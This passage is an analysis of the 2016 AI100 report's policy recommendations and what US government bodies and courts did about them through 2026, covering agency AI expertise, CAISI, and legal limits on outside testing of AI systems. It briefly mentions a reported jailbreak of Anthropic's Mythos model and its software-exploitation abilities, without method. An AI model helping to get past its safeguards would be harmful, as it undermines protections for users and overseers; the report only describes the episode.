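# The policy recommendations of Stanford's 2016 AI100 report and what became of them

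## What did the 2016 panel recommend, and did the White House take it up?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, brings together a panel of experts about every five years to assess the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. The first panel published its report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", in September 2016 and ended it with three recommendations on public policy. The panel urged governments at every level to acquire expertise in AI. It called for removing obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems. It also wanted public and private funders to pay for more interdisciplinary study of AI's effects on society. Six weeks later the White House published its own AI report, with 23 recommendations, and two of the people behind AI100 later claimed some credit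 for that report.

### The panel and its brief

AI100 grew out of a panel on the long-term effects of AI that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned in 2008. The response to the panel led Horvitz to design a study that would repeat the exercise for at least a century. Grosz and Stone (2018) recounted this history in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. Barbara Grosz of Harvard was the first chair of the Standing Committee, which directs AI100, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 2016 panel.

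When the project started in December 2014, the committee expected to have several years to choose a topic and recruit a panel. Within months it decided that AI was entering daily life too fast for that and shortened the schedule. The committee and Stone then recruited 17 people, mostly AI researchers from universities and companies, along with scholars of law, policy, political science and economics. Grosz and Stone conceded that, because of the rush, the panel was less varied in geography and discipline than they would have liked.

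The committee asked the panel to look 15 years ahead at daily life in cities, chiefly in North America, because there wasn't enough time to cover cities elsewhere properly. The panel chose eight areas: transport, healthcare, education, entertainment, jobs and the workplace, home and service robots, public safety, and communities with few resources. It left out military uses because they fell outside a study of urban life.

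### The three recommendations and the reasons for them

The recommendations appear in *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, the policy discussion near the end of AI100's 2016 report. The panel offered them as a partial answer to the worries it had just described: biased data and design choices, surveillance, and the concentration of AI expertise and wealth in a few large companies.

The panel wanted government to "define a path toward accruing technical expertise in AI at all levels". It warned that officials who cannot assess a system's safety may refuse to permit a promising application, or may take the word of industry technologists and approve a sensitive one that nobody has vetted properly. Telling officials to be more cautious would reduce the second error but increase the first, whereas better knowledge would reduce both. Besides engineers, the panel wanted people who could analyse how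 AI interacts with the aims of a government programme and with society's values.

This was more pressing because the United States had no single AI regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration with drones, the Federal Trade Commission with consumer products and the Securities and Exchange Commission with automated trading. Software crosses these boundaries because developers build modern systems out of general-purpose components from many suppliers. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every supplier to the standards of the most critical use, but it also thought it unwise to allow unregulated components in safety-critical products. It did not resolve this dilemma, but concluded that regulators would at least need greater expertise. There it cited a 2014 paper by panel member Ryan Calo. *The Case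 for a Federal Robotics Commission* had raised the worry about regulators' expertise before AI100 had a panel.

The recommendation on research was the most specific of the three, because it named two laws. These were the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. According to AI100's panel, some interpretations of these laws left it unclear whether and how academics, journalists and other researchers could reverse engineer a company's AI system to evaluate it. The panel argued that without such research, nobody could properly vet systems that have physical and other material consequences, or hold them to account. It wrote of "perceived and actual impediments". A perceived impediment can stop research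 as effectively as an actual one, for example when a researcher drops a project because a university lawyer fears a lawsuit. Two years later, Grosz and Stone summarised the recommendation in stronger terms, as a view that AI systems should be open or amenable to reverse engineering. Their summary makes a demand about how companies build their products, whereas the 2016 text is about the law.

In its funding recommendation, the panel said society was "underinvesting" in research on the social implications of AI, and it wanted the money to go to interdisciplinary teams. They might study who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes or an intelligent medical device fails, and how the law's ban on discrimination can be upheld when software makes the decision. They might also study who should gain from the efficiencies of AI, and what protection people deserve when their skills become obsolete.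 These are questions for lawyers and economists as much as for computer scientists. But the panel also listed "basic research into intelligence", so on a broad reading almost any spending on AI research would count.

The panel did not attach a budget, deadline or responsible agency to any of its recommendations. It did not estimate current spending on social research or say how many experts a government should hire. This lack of detail was perhaps inevitable in a report for the general public as well as specialists, but it makes the recommendations easy to endorse, since it would be hard to show that a government had failed to meet them.

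### What the panel took for granted

The panel expected advances in AI to come gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", and to build on existing technology, which would make it easier for people to adapt. But it allowed that a small improvement in techniques, computing power or data might occasionally lead to a game-changing application.

The panel also saw AI as a collection of specialised tools, each needing years of focused research and its own careful construction. Grosz and Stone still held this view in 2018, when they wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". They pointed out that a system that can help drive a car is no closer to being able to fold laundry.

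In *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) preferred policies that would encourage helpful innovation, spread expertise and foster corporate and civic responsibility to simply "more" or "stricter" rules. They accepted that the spread of AI would require new or retooled laws. But they feared regulation by people who did not understand the technology, and called it "a tragic mistake" where it stifled innovation, so their reluctance about regulation was tied to their case for expertise.

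The assumptions about speed and specialisation have held up poorly. AI100's third panel published its report on 10 November 2026. The last of its twelve main findings, as listed in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that few people had predicted where AI would be today. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the 12-member panel, said that powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021 (quoted in Constantin, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, 2026). The panel attributed the main advances to scaling, meaning the use of ever more computing power and data. Even insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for a November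 2026 talk by Wooldridge.

In fairness to the 2016 panel, this finding concerns the years after 2021, and Wooldridge's talk revisited the second panel's forecasts. The 2016 panel had even named computing power and data as possible sources of surprise. But it expected them to produce an occasional striking application, and they produced a general technique instead.

Faster progress does not refute the recommendations. If anything, it makes expertise more urgent, because officials have less time to learn on the job, though defining "a path" toward expertise now sounds slow. The panel's reluctance to support stricter regulation is harder to defend, because relying on each agency to adapt its own rules is easier when the technology changes slowly.

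### What the later panels said about government

The tone had changed by 2021, when the second panel wrote in AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* that "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly". It wanted governments to invest significantly more in research, development and regulation, and in multidisciplinary research to support them. This repeated the 2016 request for funding and extended it to regulation itself. The panel still did not propose a general AI law for the United States. It thought common rules across industries, such as rules on the use of data, might bring more consistency, but that it was too early to write them. In the meantime, it recommended wider use of what the FDA calls regulatory science (research into how to regulate well), and of testing and rules graded by risk.

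The 2021 panel's clearest statement on expertise was that governments would have to work hard to have the technical expertise and capacity to apply safety standards to military AI, a subject the 2016 panel had left out. In its answer on the role of government, the 2021 panel did not return to the CFAA, the DMCA or the legal position of outside researchers.

In 2021, AI100 also issued an annotated edition of the 2016 report, an obvious place to record what became of the recommendations. Its policy page, *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)*, reproduces the original text without commenting on any of the three.

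In the findings that Smith listed, the 2026 panel described the state of AI governance more than it recommended changes. It found that governance was fragmented and increasingly a matter of national security, and that states agreed little on its direction. It also found that the public had little say in how companies develop and deploy a technology that is changing billions of lives.

### The White House report of October 2016

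The US government had its first chance to act on the recommendations almost at once, when the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 12 October 2016. The council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. One of its subcommittees, set up that May, wrote the report after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran a public consultation over the spring and summer.

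The match is closest on expertise. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that effective regulation of AI requires agencies to have technical expertise in-house, at senior level and at every stage of rulemaking. Four of its recommendations follow from this or from the related aim of helping agencies to use AI themselves:

- Recommendation 3: improve the capacity of key agencies to apply AI to their work. The council's example of the gap was the Department of Labor, which had $14 million for research and development when the National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion.
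- Recommendation 4: form a community of AI practitioners across government and put AI into the training of federal employees.
- Recommendation 5: bring senior technical experts into decisions on the regulation of AI products, with enough "seats at the table".
- Recommendation 6: use every available hiring and exchange scheme, such as the one that lets university staff work in a federal agency for a time.

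Recommendation 10, which had no equivalent in the 2016 panel's report, called for the subcommittee to monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones that might foreshadow a leap in capability. One possible milestone was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to many new ones. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, but it proposed a way for government to find out if that view was wrong.

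The AI100 panel had also asked for expertise at all levels of government, while the council's staffing proposals covered only federal agencies. The panel had warned against officials relying on industry's word. The council said nothing as direct, and in recommendation 12 it asked industry to keep government informed of its progress.

The two documents differ on outside research. None of the National Science and Technology Council's 23 recommendations mentions the CFAA or the DMCA. The council did discuss the *ProPublica* investigation that found evidence of racial bias in a commercial tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. It also explained black-box testing, in which an examiner feeds a system invented cases and observes the results. But it did not ask whether an outsider who tested a company's product this way might be breaking the law. Its fairness proposals concerned government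 as a user and buyer of AI. Under recommendation 16, federal agencies would take extra care to verify any system that helps them make important decisions about individuals. Under recommendation 17, agencies that pay for such systems through grants to states and cities would review the grant terms, so that the products are sufficiently transparent and come with evidence that they are effective and fair. A city might then demand evidence from its supplier, but journalists and academics would gain no new protection.

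Like the panel, the council saw underinvestment, but its concern was basic AI research, where a private firm bears the cost and everyone shares the benefit. Recommendation 13 therefore gave priority to basic and long-term research. The council left to a footnote the need for a strong research community outside the technical disciplines to study AI's effects on the economy, society and health. Its main report is only part of the White House's response, because it left detailed research priorities to a companion document, the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. In recommendation 15, the council also promised a study of automation and jobs by the end of the year. The White House published that study, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016. It covered one of the social effects the AI100 panel had listed, though a single government study does not amount to a funding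 programme.

### Did AI100 shape the White House report?

Grosz and Stone, who led the project and were hardly neutral, wrote in their 2018 article that the AI100 report had "helped shape" both the OSTP workshops and the resulting reports. Their only reference for this claim is a White House blog post about the October report.

The claim that the AI100 report shaped the workshops does not fit the dates. OSTP and its partners held five workshops, in Seattle on 24 May, Washington on 7 June, Palo Alto on 23 June, Pittsburgh on 28 June and New York on 7 July. The report came out on 1 September, eight weeks after the last one. Its ideas might still have reached the workshops before it was published. The panel had drafted its sections at a meeting in February 2016, Stanford co-hosted the Palo Alto workshop, and panel members could have passed on their ideas in conversation, which is plausible in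 a field where the same people kept meeting. Terah Lyons, an OSTP adviser who served on the staff of the White House subcommittee, later joined the steering committee of the AI Index, an offshoot of AI100. But Grosz and Stone described no such exchange, and knowing someone is weak evidence of having influenced them.

The 2016 AI100 report came out early enough that it could have influenced the White House reports. The National Science and Technology Council drew on AI100 in two places. It referred readers to the 2016 report's appendix for a fuller history of AI, and it mentioned AI100 among several projects that try to forecast the field. It did not cite AI100 in its discussions of expertise in agencies, fairness or research funding, where the recommendations would have been relevant.

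Officials do not cite everything that influences them, so the panel may still have had some effect. But a simpler explanation for the resemblance is that two groups consulting the same profession in the same year will probably reach similar conclusions independently. The council received 161 responses to its public request for comments and heard from experts at five workshops. Most of the commenters opposed broad regulation of AI and wanted agencies to adapt their existing rules, which is close to what the AI100 panel thought.

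### Three tests

The October report shows why asking whether government "followed" the panel requires separating adoption, implementation and influence. Adoption means that the idea entered a law, an executive order or an official policy. Implementation means that somebody carried it out: agencies hired the experts, researchers could work without legal risk, or the money reached the people who study social effects. Influence means that the AI100 report helped bring this about.

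A recommendation can be adopted without being funded, and its aim can be achieved without any policymaker acting on it. The White House adopted a version of the expertise recommendation in October 2016, but as advice to agencies, with no new money and a little over three months before President Obama left office. Congress can authorise spending up to a certain sum on a programme and then never appropriate the funds. A court can narrow a statute for its own reasons and so remove an obstacle to research that no policymaker had tried to address.

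Influence is the hardest of the three to establish. The panel's ideas were public and not unusual, so a policy's resemblance to them is weak evidence. Better evidence would be a citation where the policy takes up the idea, or testimony from an official who helped draft it. A shared distinctive detail would also be some evidence, such as the panel's pairing of the CFAA with the DMCA as obstacles to AI research, provided that others had not already made the same complaint.

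## Has the US government gained the AI expertise the panel asked for?

Congress and both presidents since 2017 have adopted some version of the panel's first recommendation. By the end of 2024, the federal government had a chief AI officer in each major agency, about 250 newly hired specialists and a small office that tested the most advanced models. In 2025 it dismissed or lost many of its technologists. In June 2026 the government made its most drastic decision yet about an AI model, and the testing office apparently had little influence on it.

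### The first orders and statutes

President Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term. Such orders bind federal agencies until a president revokes them. Order 13859, signed in February 2019, mostly concerned research and competition with other countries, but it also required agencies with regulatory powers to review how those powers applied to AI and send plans to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president. An agency would struggle to write such a plan without people who understand both AI and its own rules, the combination the AI100 panel wanted.

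Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI. It set principles for trustworthy AI, required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, and directed personnel officials to look for ways to bring in experts through existing fellowships and exchanges.

Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month, four years after the panel reported. The act gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. It gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 18 months to identify the skills that AI work requires. The personnel office also had to estimate how many federal employees held AI jobs and forecast how many the agencies would need.

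The AI Training Act of October 2022 was narrower. It required OMB to provide AI training for officials who buy technology, so that they would know what a product could do and what risks it carried. This modestly addressed the panel's fear that officials would take industry's word. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, ran the courses and counted more than 4,800 participants in 2023.

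None of these texts mentions AI100. Presidents and legislators rarely credit reports in legal documents, so the omission is only weak evidence that the report had no influence. But the recommendation also lacks any distinctive detail that could be traced to later policy. The White House had proposed training, exchanges and better hiring in its own October 2016 report, and most advisers would have suggested the same.

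### What the auditors could verify

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, by the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho, examined how well the government had carried out the two orders and the AI in Government Act. The researchers went through the texts line by line and counted 45 required actions. They then searched public sources for evidence that each had been done, and could verify fewer than 40 per cent.

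They also looked for AI inventories at up to 220 agencies. Nearly half had published none, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. An earlier version of the work, a December 2022 white paper, reported that about 88 per cent of the agencies examined had not published the regulatory plan that order 13859 called for.

Under this method, an agency that sent its plan to OMB but never posted it would look the same as one that wrote no plan, so the 40 per cent reflects what the public could check more than what officials did. The count also gives a trivial deadline the same weight as a government-wide forecast of staffing. And a requirement could count as met because a document existed, whatever its quality, so the method could overstate agencies' compliance as well as understate it.

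The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had access to more than public records, and it found gaps that were not just due to unpublished documents. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had supplied complete information about them. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

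The central offices also missed their deadlines. The Office of Personnel Management published its list of AI skills in July 2023, a year late. In March 2024, OMB issued the guidance that had been due in September 2021. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) called the record on all three measures "weak and inconsistent".

### New York City's experts without access

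The panel had asked for expertise at all levels of government, and New York City was among the first to seek it. In 2018 the city convened a task force of officials, academics and advocates to recommend how to govern the automated systems its agencies used to make decisions. Several members soon complained that the city would not tell them which systems it used. The task force published general advice in November 2019, and the mayor created a post to manage the city's algorithms. The next mayor's administration merged that office into a new technology agency in 2022.

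In February 2023 the New York State Comptroller, who audits New York City, found that the city still had no effective framework for governing AI and that individual agencies had improvised their own. The city had brought experts together but denied them the information they needed, a problem the panel's recommendation did not account for.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than any earlier measure. It required major agencies to appoint chief AI officers and started what the White House called an AI talent surge, with wider use of special hiring powers and a task force to speed up recruitment. The same week, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has few enforcement powers. In August 2024 the institute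 signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before release.

The White House said in October 2024 that the surge had brought more than 250 AI practitioners into government. The administration was reporting on its own program a week before an election, and it did not say how many of those people stayed. Even if accurate, the figure is small compared with a civilian workforce of more than two million. Many of the chief AI officers were already their agency's chief information, technology or data officer and took on the new title as a second job.

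Still, the government carried out this order better than the earlier ones. The GAO found in September 2024 that agencies had met all 13 management and staffing requirements it checked. Most of these were assigned to a few central offices and involved steps such as convening the task force, which are easier than building AI expertise across hundreds of agencies.

### Revocation and job cuts

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a sharp shift from governing the risks of AI to winning a race against China. Policy on expertise inside agencies changed less. OMB's replacement guidance of April 2025 kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and minimum safeguards for AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety.

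The staff fared worse than the rules. On 20 January 2025 President Trump also turned the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, into the US DOGE Service, the base of the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In February DOGE dismissed dozens of the team, and another 21, including engineers and data scientists, resigned together. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a unit of about 90 people that built software for other agencies. Few of these people were strictly AI specialists, but agencies relied on them to judge whether a technical product worked. The cuts also fell heavily on recent recruits, a group that included everyone hired in the surge, because federal employees on probation have little protection from dismissal.

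Meanwhile, the number of AI uses that agencies reported rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies, according to a Brookings Institution study summarised by the Digital Government Hub (2026). The study also found that implementation was highly uneven. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but there are clearly more AI systems that someone in government should understand.

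The administration began recruiting again in December 2025 with the US Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. Technology companies agreed to lend experienced managers. The plan addresses a real difficulty. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even average AI specialists. But two-year terms do little to build up knowledge within government. The panel worried about officials' dependence on industry, so it might also have questioned whether managers on loan from a company would judge that company's products freely.

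### A small testing centre

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This office is the closest thing the government has built since 2016 to what the panel described. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI.

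CAISI is also very small. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for it, and a $10 million loan from a government modernisation fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Transformer reported that its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The loan accounts for the difference between the two ratios, and both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

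The difference seems to show in the companies' safety reports. According to Transformer, the reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws in confidence, so this is weak evidence about its skill, but it does suggest that the British institute has more visible effect.

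Giving CAISI more money has support in both the administration and Congress. Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, told a House hearing in 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. A bill to establish the centre in law cleared the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, although an earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. IFP, a think tank that wants a stronger CAISI, considers the centre's present budget too small for the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gave it.

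CAISI had problems besides money in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about this in a letter on 26 June.

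### The model withdrawal of June 2026

The panel feared that uninformed officials would block useful systems or allow dangerous ones. In June 2026 the government had to decide whether to allow a model with unusual abilities.

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. The government would have access for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nonetheless argued that the benchmark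 could be the basis for a workable mandatory system, since officials could use it to measure when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Ten days later, when the benchmark had barely begun, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

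Most of what is known about the technical assessment comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the decision was apparently triggered when Amazon reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and that it was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold. Transformer's later article adds that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But the tests seem to have had little influence. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

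The government has not published CAISI's results, the evidence from Amazon or the level of risk it considered unacceptable. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether officials needlessly blocked a useful product or contained a real danger for three weeks. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress' severe critique of the process, says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

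The episode only partly fits the panel's account of error. If the reports are right, officials did rely on a company's word, as the panel had feared, but they did so to restrict another company's product rather than to approve one. Ignorance was also only part of the problem, because the government employed people who could test the model, and apparently they did. Nobody had a legal duty to listen to them. The White House report of October 2016 came closer to addressing this problem when it asked for technical experts to have "seats at the table".

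A different kind of expertise might also have helped. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export regulations a strained fit for the action. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for AI model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

### Review behind closed doors

Government approval soon became routine. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American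 Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. In September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for information about the framework.

The secrecy makes it harder to judge the government's expertise. The panel wanted that expertise partly so that the public could trust official decisions about AI. The National Security Agency may well have excellent people working on the classified benchmark, but the public can't tell a sound technical review from a political favour using the public record.

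In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. The move could give the experts the influence they lacked in June, but critics quoted by ABC News feared that the White House would alter or mute the experts' findings to suit the technology industry. With publication stopped, outsiders would have trouble detecting such changes.

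The administration has also turned to private expertise. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave leading AI companies until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The companies have agreed, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Auditors may know more than an understaffed agency, but the companies choose and pay them. The government would also need its own experts to tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one.

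### What the pending bills would add

Three bills before Congress would give federal experts the authority they lacked in June. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The three proposals differ in how much expertise the government itself would need. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. It would also let CAISI require limits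 on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

That would be the fullest adoption yet of the panel's idea, and the hardest to staff. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. In that time, a centre with about $15 million a year would have to hire evaluators who could work alongside the developers of the most advanced models. It would be competing for these people with the companies they would inspect.

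## Can outside researchers now lawfully test companies' AI systems?

An outside researcher who tests a company's AI system now runs little risk of federal prosecution if the test uses only what the company offers to any user. That risk has fallen since 2016 because of court rulings and a change in Justice Department policy. Copyright law has changed less, and in 2024 the government refused to make an exception for research on AI bias. The main obstacle today, which the AI100 panel did not name, is that companies can forbid testing in their terms of service and close the accounts of people who do it anyway.

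### What the two laws forbid

To test whether a hiring website favours men, a researcher might register pairs of fictitious job seekers who are identical except for names that suggest different sexes, then compare the openings the site shows them. The 2018 court opinion in *Sandvig v. Sessions* likens such audits to the paired tests long used offline, in which two people who differ in one protected trait apply for the same job or house.

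AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* notes that a trait such as race may correlate strongly with something innocuous, such as a zip code, even when the system never receives the trait. A company can therefore truthfully say that its software ignores race while the software still discriminates, so the outcomes need testing. But if the hiring site's terms of service require real names, they forbid testing it with fictitious applicants.

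The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It applies to almost any internet-connected computer, and companies can sue under it if they have suffered enough loss. In 2016 it was unclear who decided what was authorised. On a broad reading, a website's terms set the limits, so a researcher who gave a false first name to a site with a real-name policy would commit a federal crime, as EFF, a digital rights group, explained. In July 2016, two months before the panel published its report, a federal appeals court in California held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that breaking a site's terms was not enough to violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after the company had expressly withdrawn permission could violate it. Other appeals courts had read the statute more broadly.

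Section 1201 of the DMCA bans bypassing technical locks. Congress passed it in 1998 to deter piracy, but breaking a lock is enough to violate it, even if the researcher copies nothing. For AI systems, it was unclear which defences counted as locks. Encryption on a phone app clearly could count, but a login page or a query limit was harder to classify.

Unclear law deters research because a lawsuit is expensive even for a researcher who wins, while the benefits of the research go mostly to other people. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* describes good-faith security researchers working in fear of threats, lawsuits and criminal penalties, and traces much of this fear to the two laws. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2017) blamed the "unduly vague" CFAA for discouraging research. Both groups were campaigning for change. The size of the effect is hard to measure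 because abandoned projects usually leave no public record, and this lack of evidence later counted against the researchers.

### How the courts narrowed the CFAA

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the broad reading in court at the end of June 2016, before the panel had published. The Parallax's *Legality of scientific research at stake in CFAA lawsuit (Q&A)* covered the suit at the time. The ACLU sued for four professors and a media organisation, some of whom planned almost exactly the test described above. They argued that the CFAA violated their right to free speech by making this research a crime.

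In March 2018, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington found that the CFAA did not prohibit most of the plans but did prohibit the fictitious accounts, and he allowed the constitutional claim about those accounts to proceed, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*. In March 2020 Bates changed course and held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. *Clarifying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (Schneier, 2020) reported that Bates thought it unreasonable to make it a crime to break such terms, which are long, complex and often revised, and which many users never see.

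The ruling gave the researchers what they wanted, but only limited protection. Because their plans were not crimes, Bates dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protected them. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted that the ruling did not bind other courts. Websites could also still sue over a breach of their terms.

The Supreme Court gave researchers firmer support in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had taken about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The government argued that using it for another purpose exceeded his authorised access.

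The case depended on the meaning of the word "so". The CFAA says that people exceed their authorised access when they use it to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to refer to the circumstances, including the officer's purpose. By six votes to three, the Court took it to refer to the method, which was using a computer the person has permission to access. Van Buren could open the database with valid credentials, so his motive did not matter. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer. The majority added that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people, for example for using a pseudonym on Facebook. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas relied on ordinary ideas of property, giving the example of a valet who may park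 a car but may not take it for a joyride.

The majority's reasoning favors the researcher at the hiring site. The gate appears to be up because anyone can register, and the Court's pseudonym example resembles what the researcher does. But in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. A company could still argue that its real-name rule is a condition of entry. That argument would be weaker than in 2016, though it would be stronger if the company had already banned the researcher and the researcher came back under another name.

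### Does the Justice Department's policy cover research on bias?

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must also try to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. A hiring system that ranks women lower may be working as its engineers built it, with no flaw that an intruder could exploit. Calling the discrimination a safety problem would do little to bring a test for it under the policy, because the definition still requires the researcher to be looking for a security flaw.

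Another part of the policy does protect the hiring test. Prosecutors are not to bring charges merely because someone broke a contractual limit on access, and the announcement gives the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. Before adopting the policy, the Justice Department had spent four years defending the CFAA against researchers who wanted to create such accounts.

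Federal prosecutors must follow the policy and consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the CFAA, according to Legal News (2022). But the department can change the policy without Congress, and state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer crime laws, need not follow it. The policy also does not affect private lawsuits, so Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warned researchers not to treat it as a firm assurance against liability.

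### The locks that copyright law protects

Typing a false name into a registration form does not bypass any technical protection, so the basic hiring test probably does not violate section 1201. Automating the test raises the risk. In 2007, in *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies*, a federal court found that software designed to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots, probably violated the section. Decrypting the hiring site's phone app to see how it ranks candidates would be riskier still, and a researcher needs an exemption for work like that.

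Congress created a few permanent exemptions and a procedure for granting temporary ones. Every three years the Copyright Office collects petitions and evidence, and its head, the Register of Copyrights, advises the Librarian of Congress on which exemptions to grant. Petitioners must show that the ban is hampering, or probably will hamper, lawful uses of a particular class of works. Each exemption lasts three years, and the Office has a shorter procedure for renewing those that face no serious opposition.

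The Librarian granted a broad exemption for security research in October 2015 but delayed most of it for a year, so most of it was not yet in force when the panel published its report. The exemption covered only certain kinds of device, and the research could not violate any other law, including the CFAA. Researchers who were unsure whether their work violated the CFAA therefore could not be sure that the exemption covered it. For the 2018 review, the computer scientists Felten and Halderman asked the Office to remove these and other limits because their ambiguity deterred research. The Librarian loosened the device restrictions that year and dropped the condition about other laws in 2021, but warned that the exemption was no defence against violating those laws.

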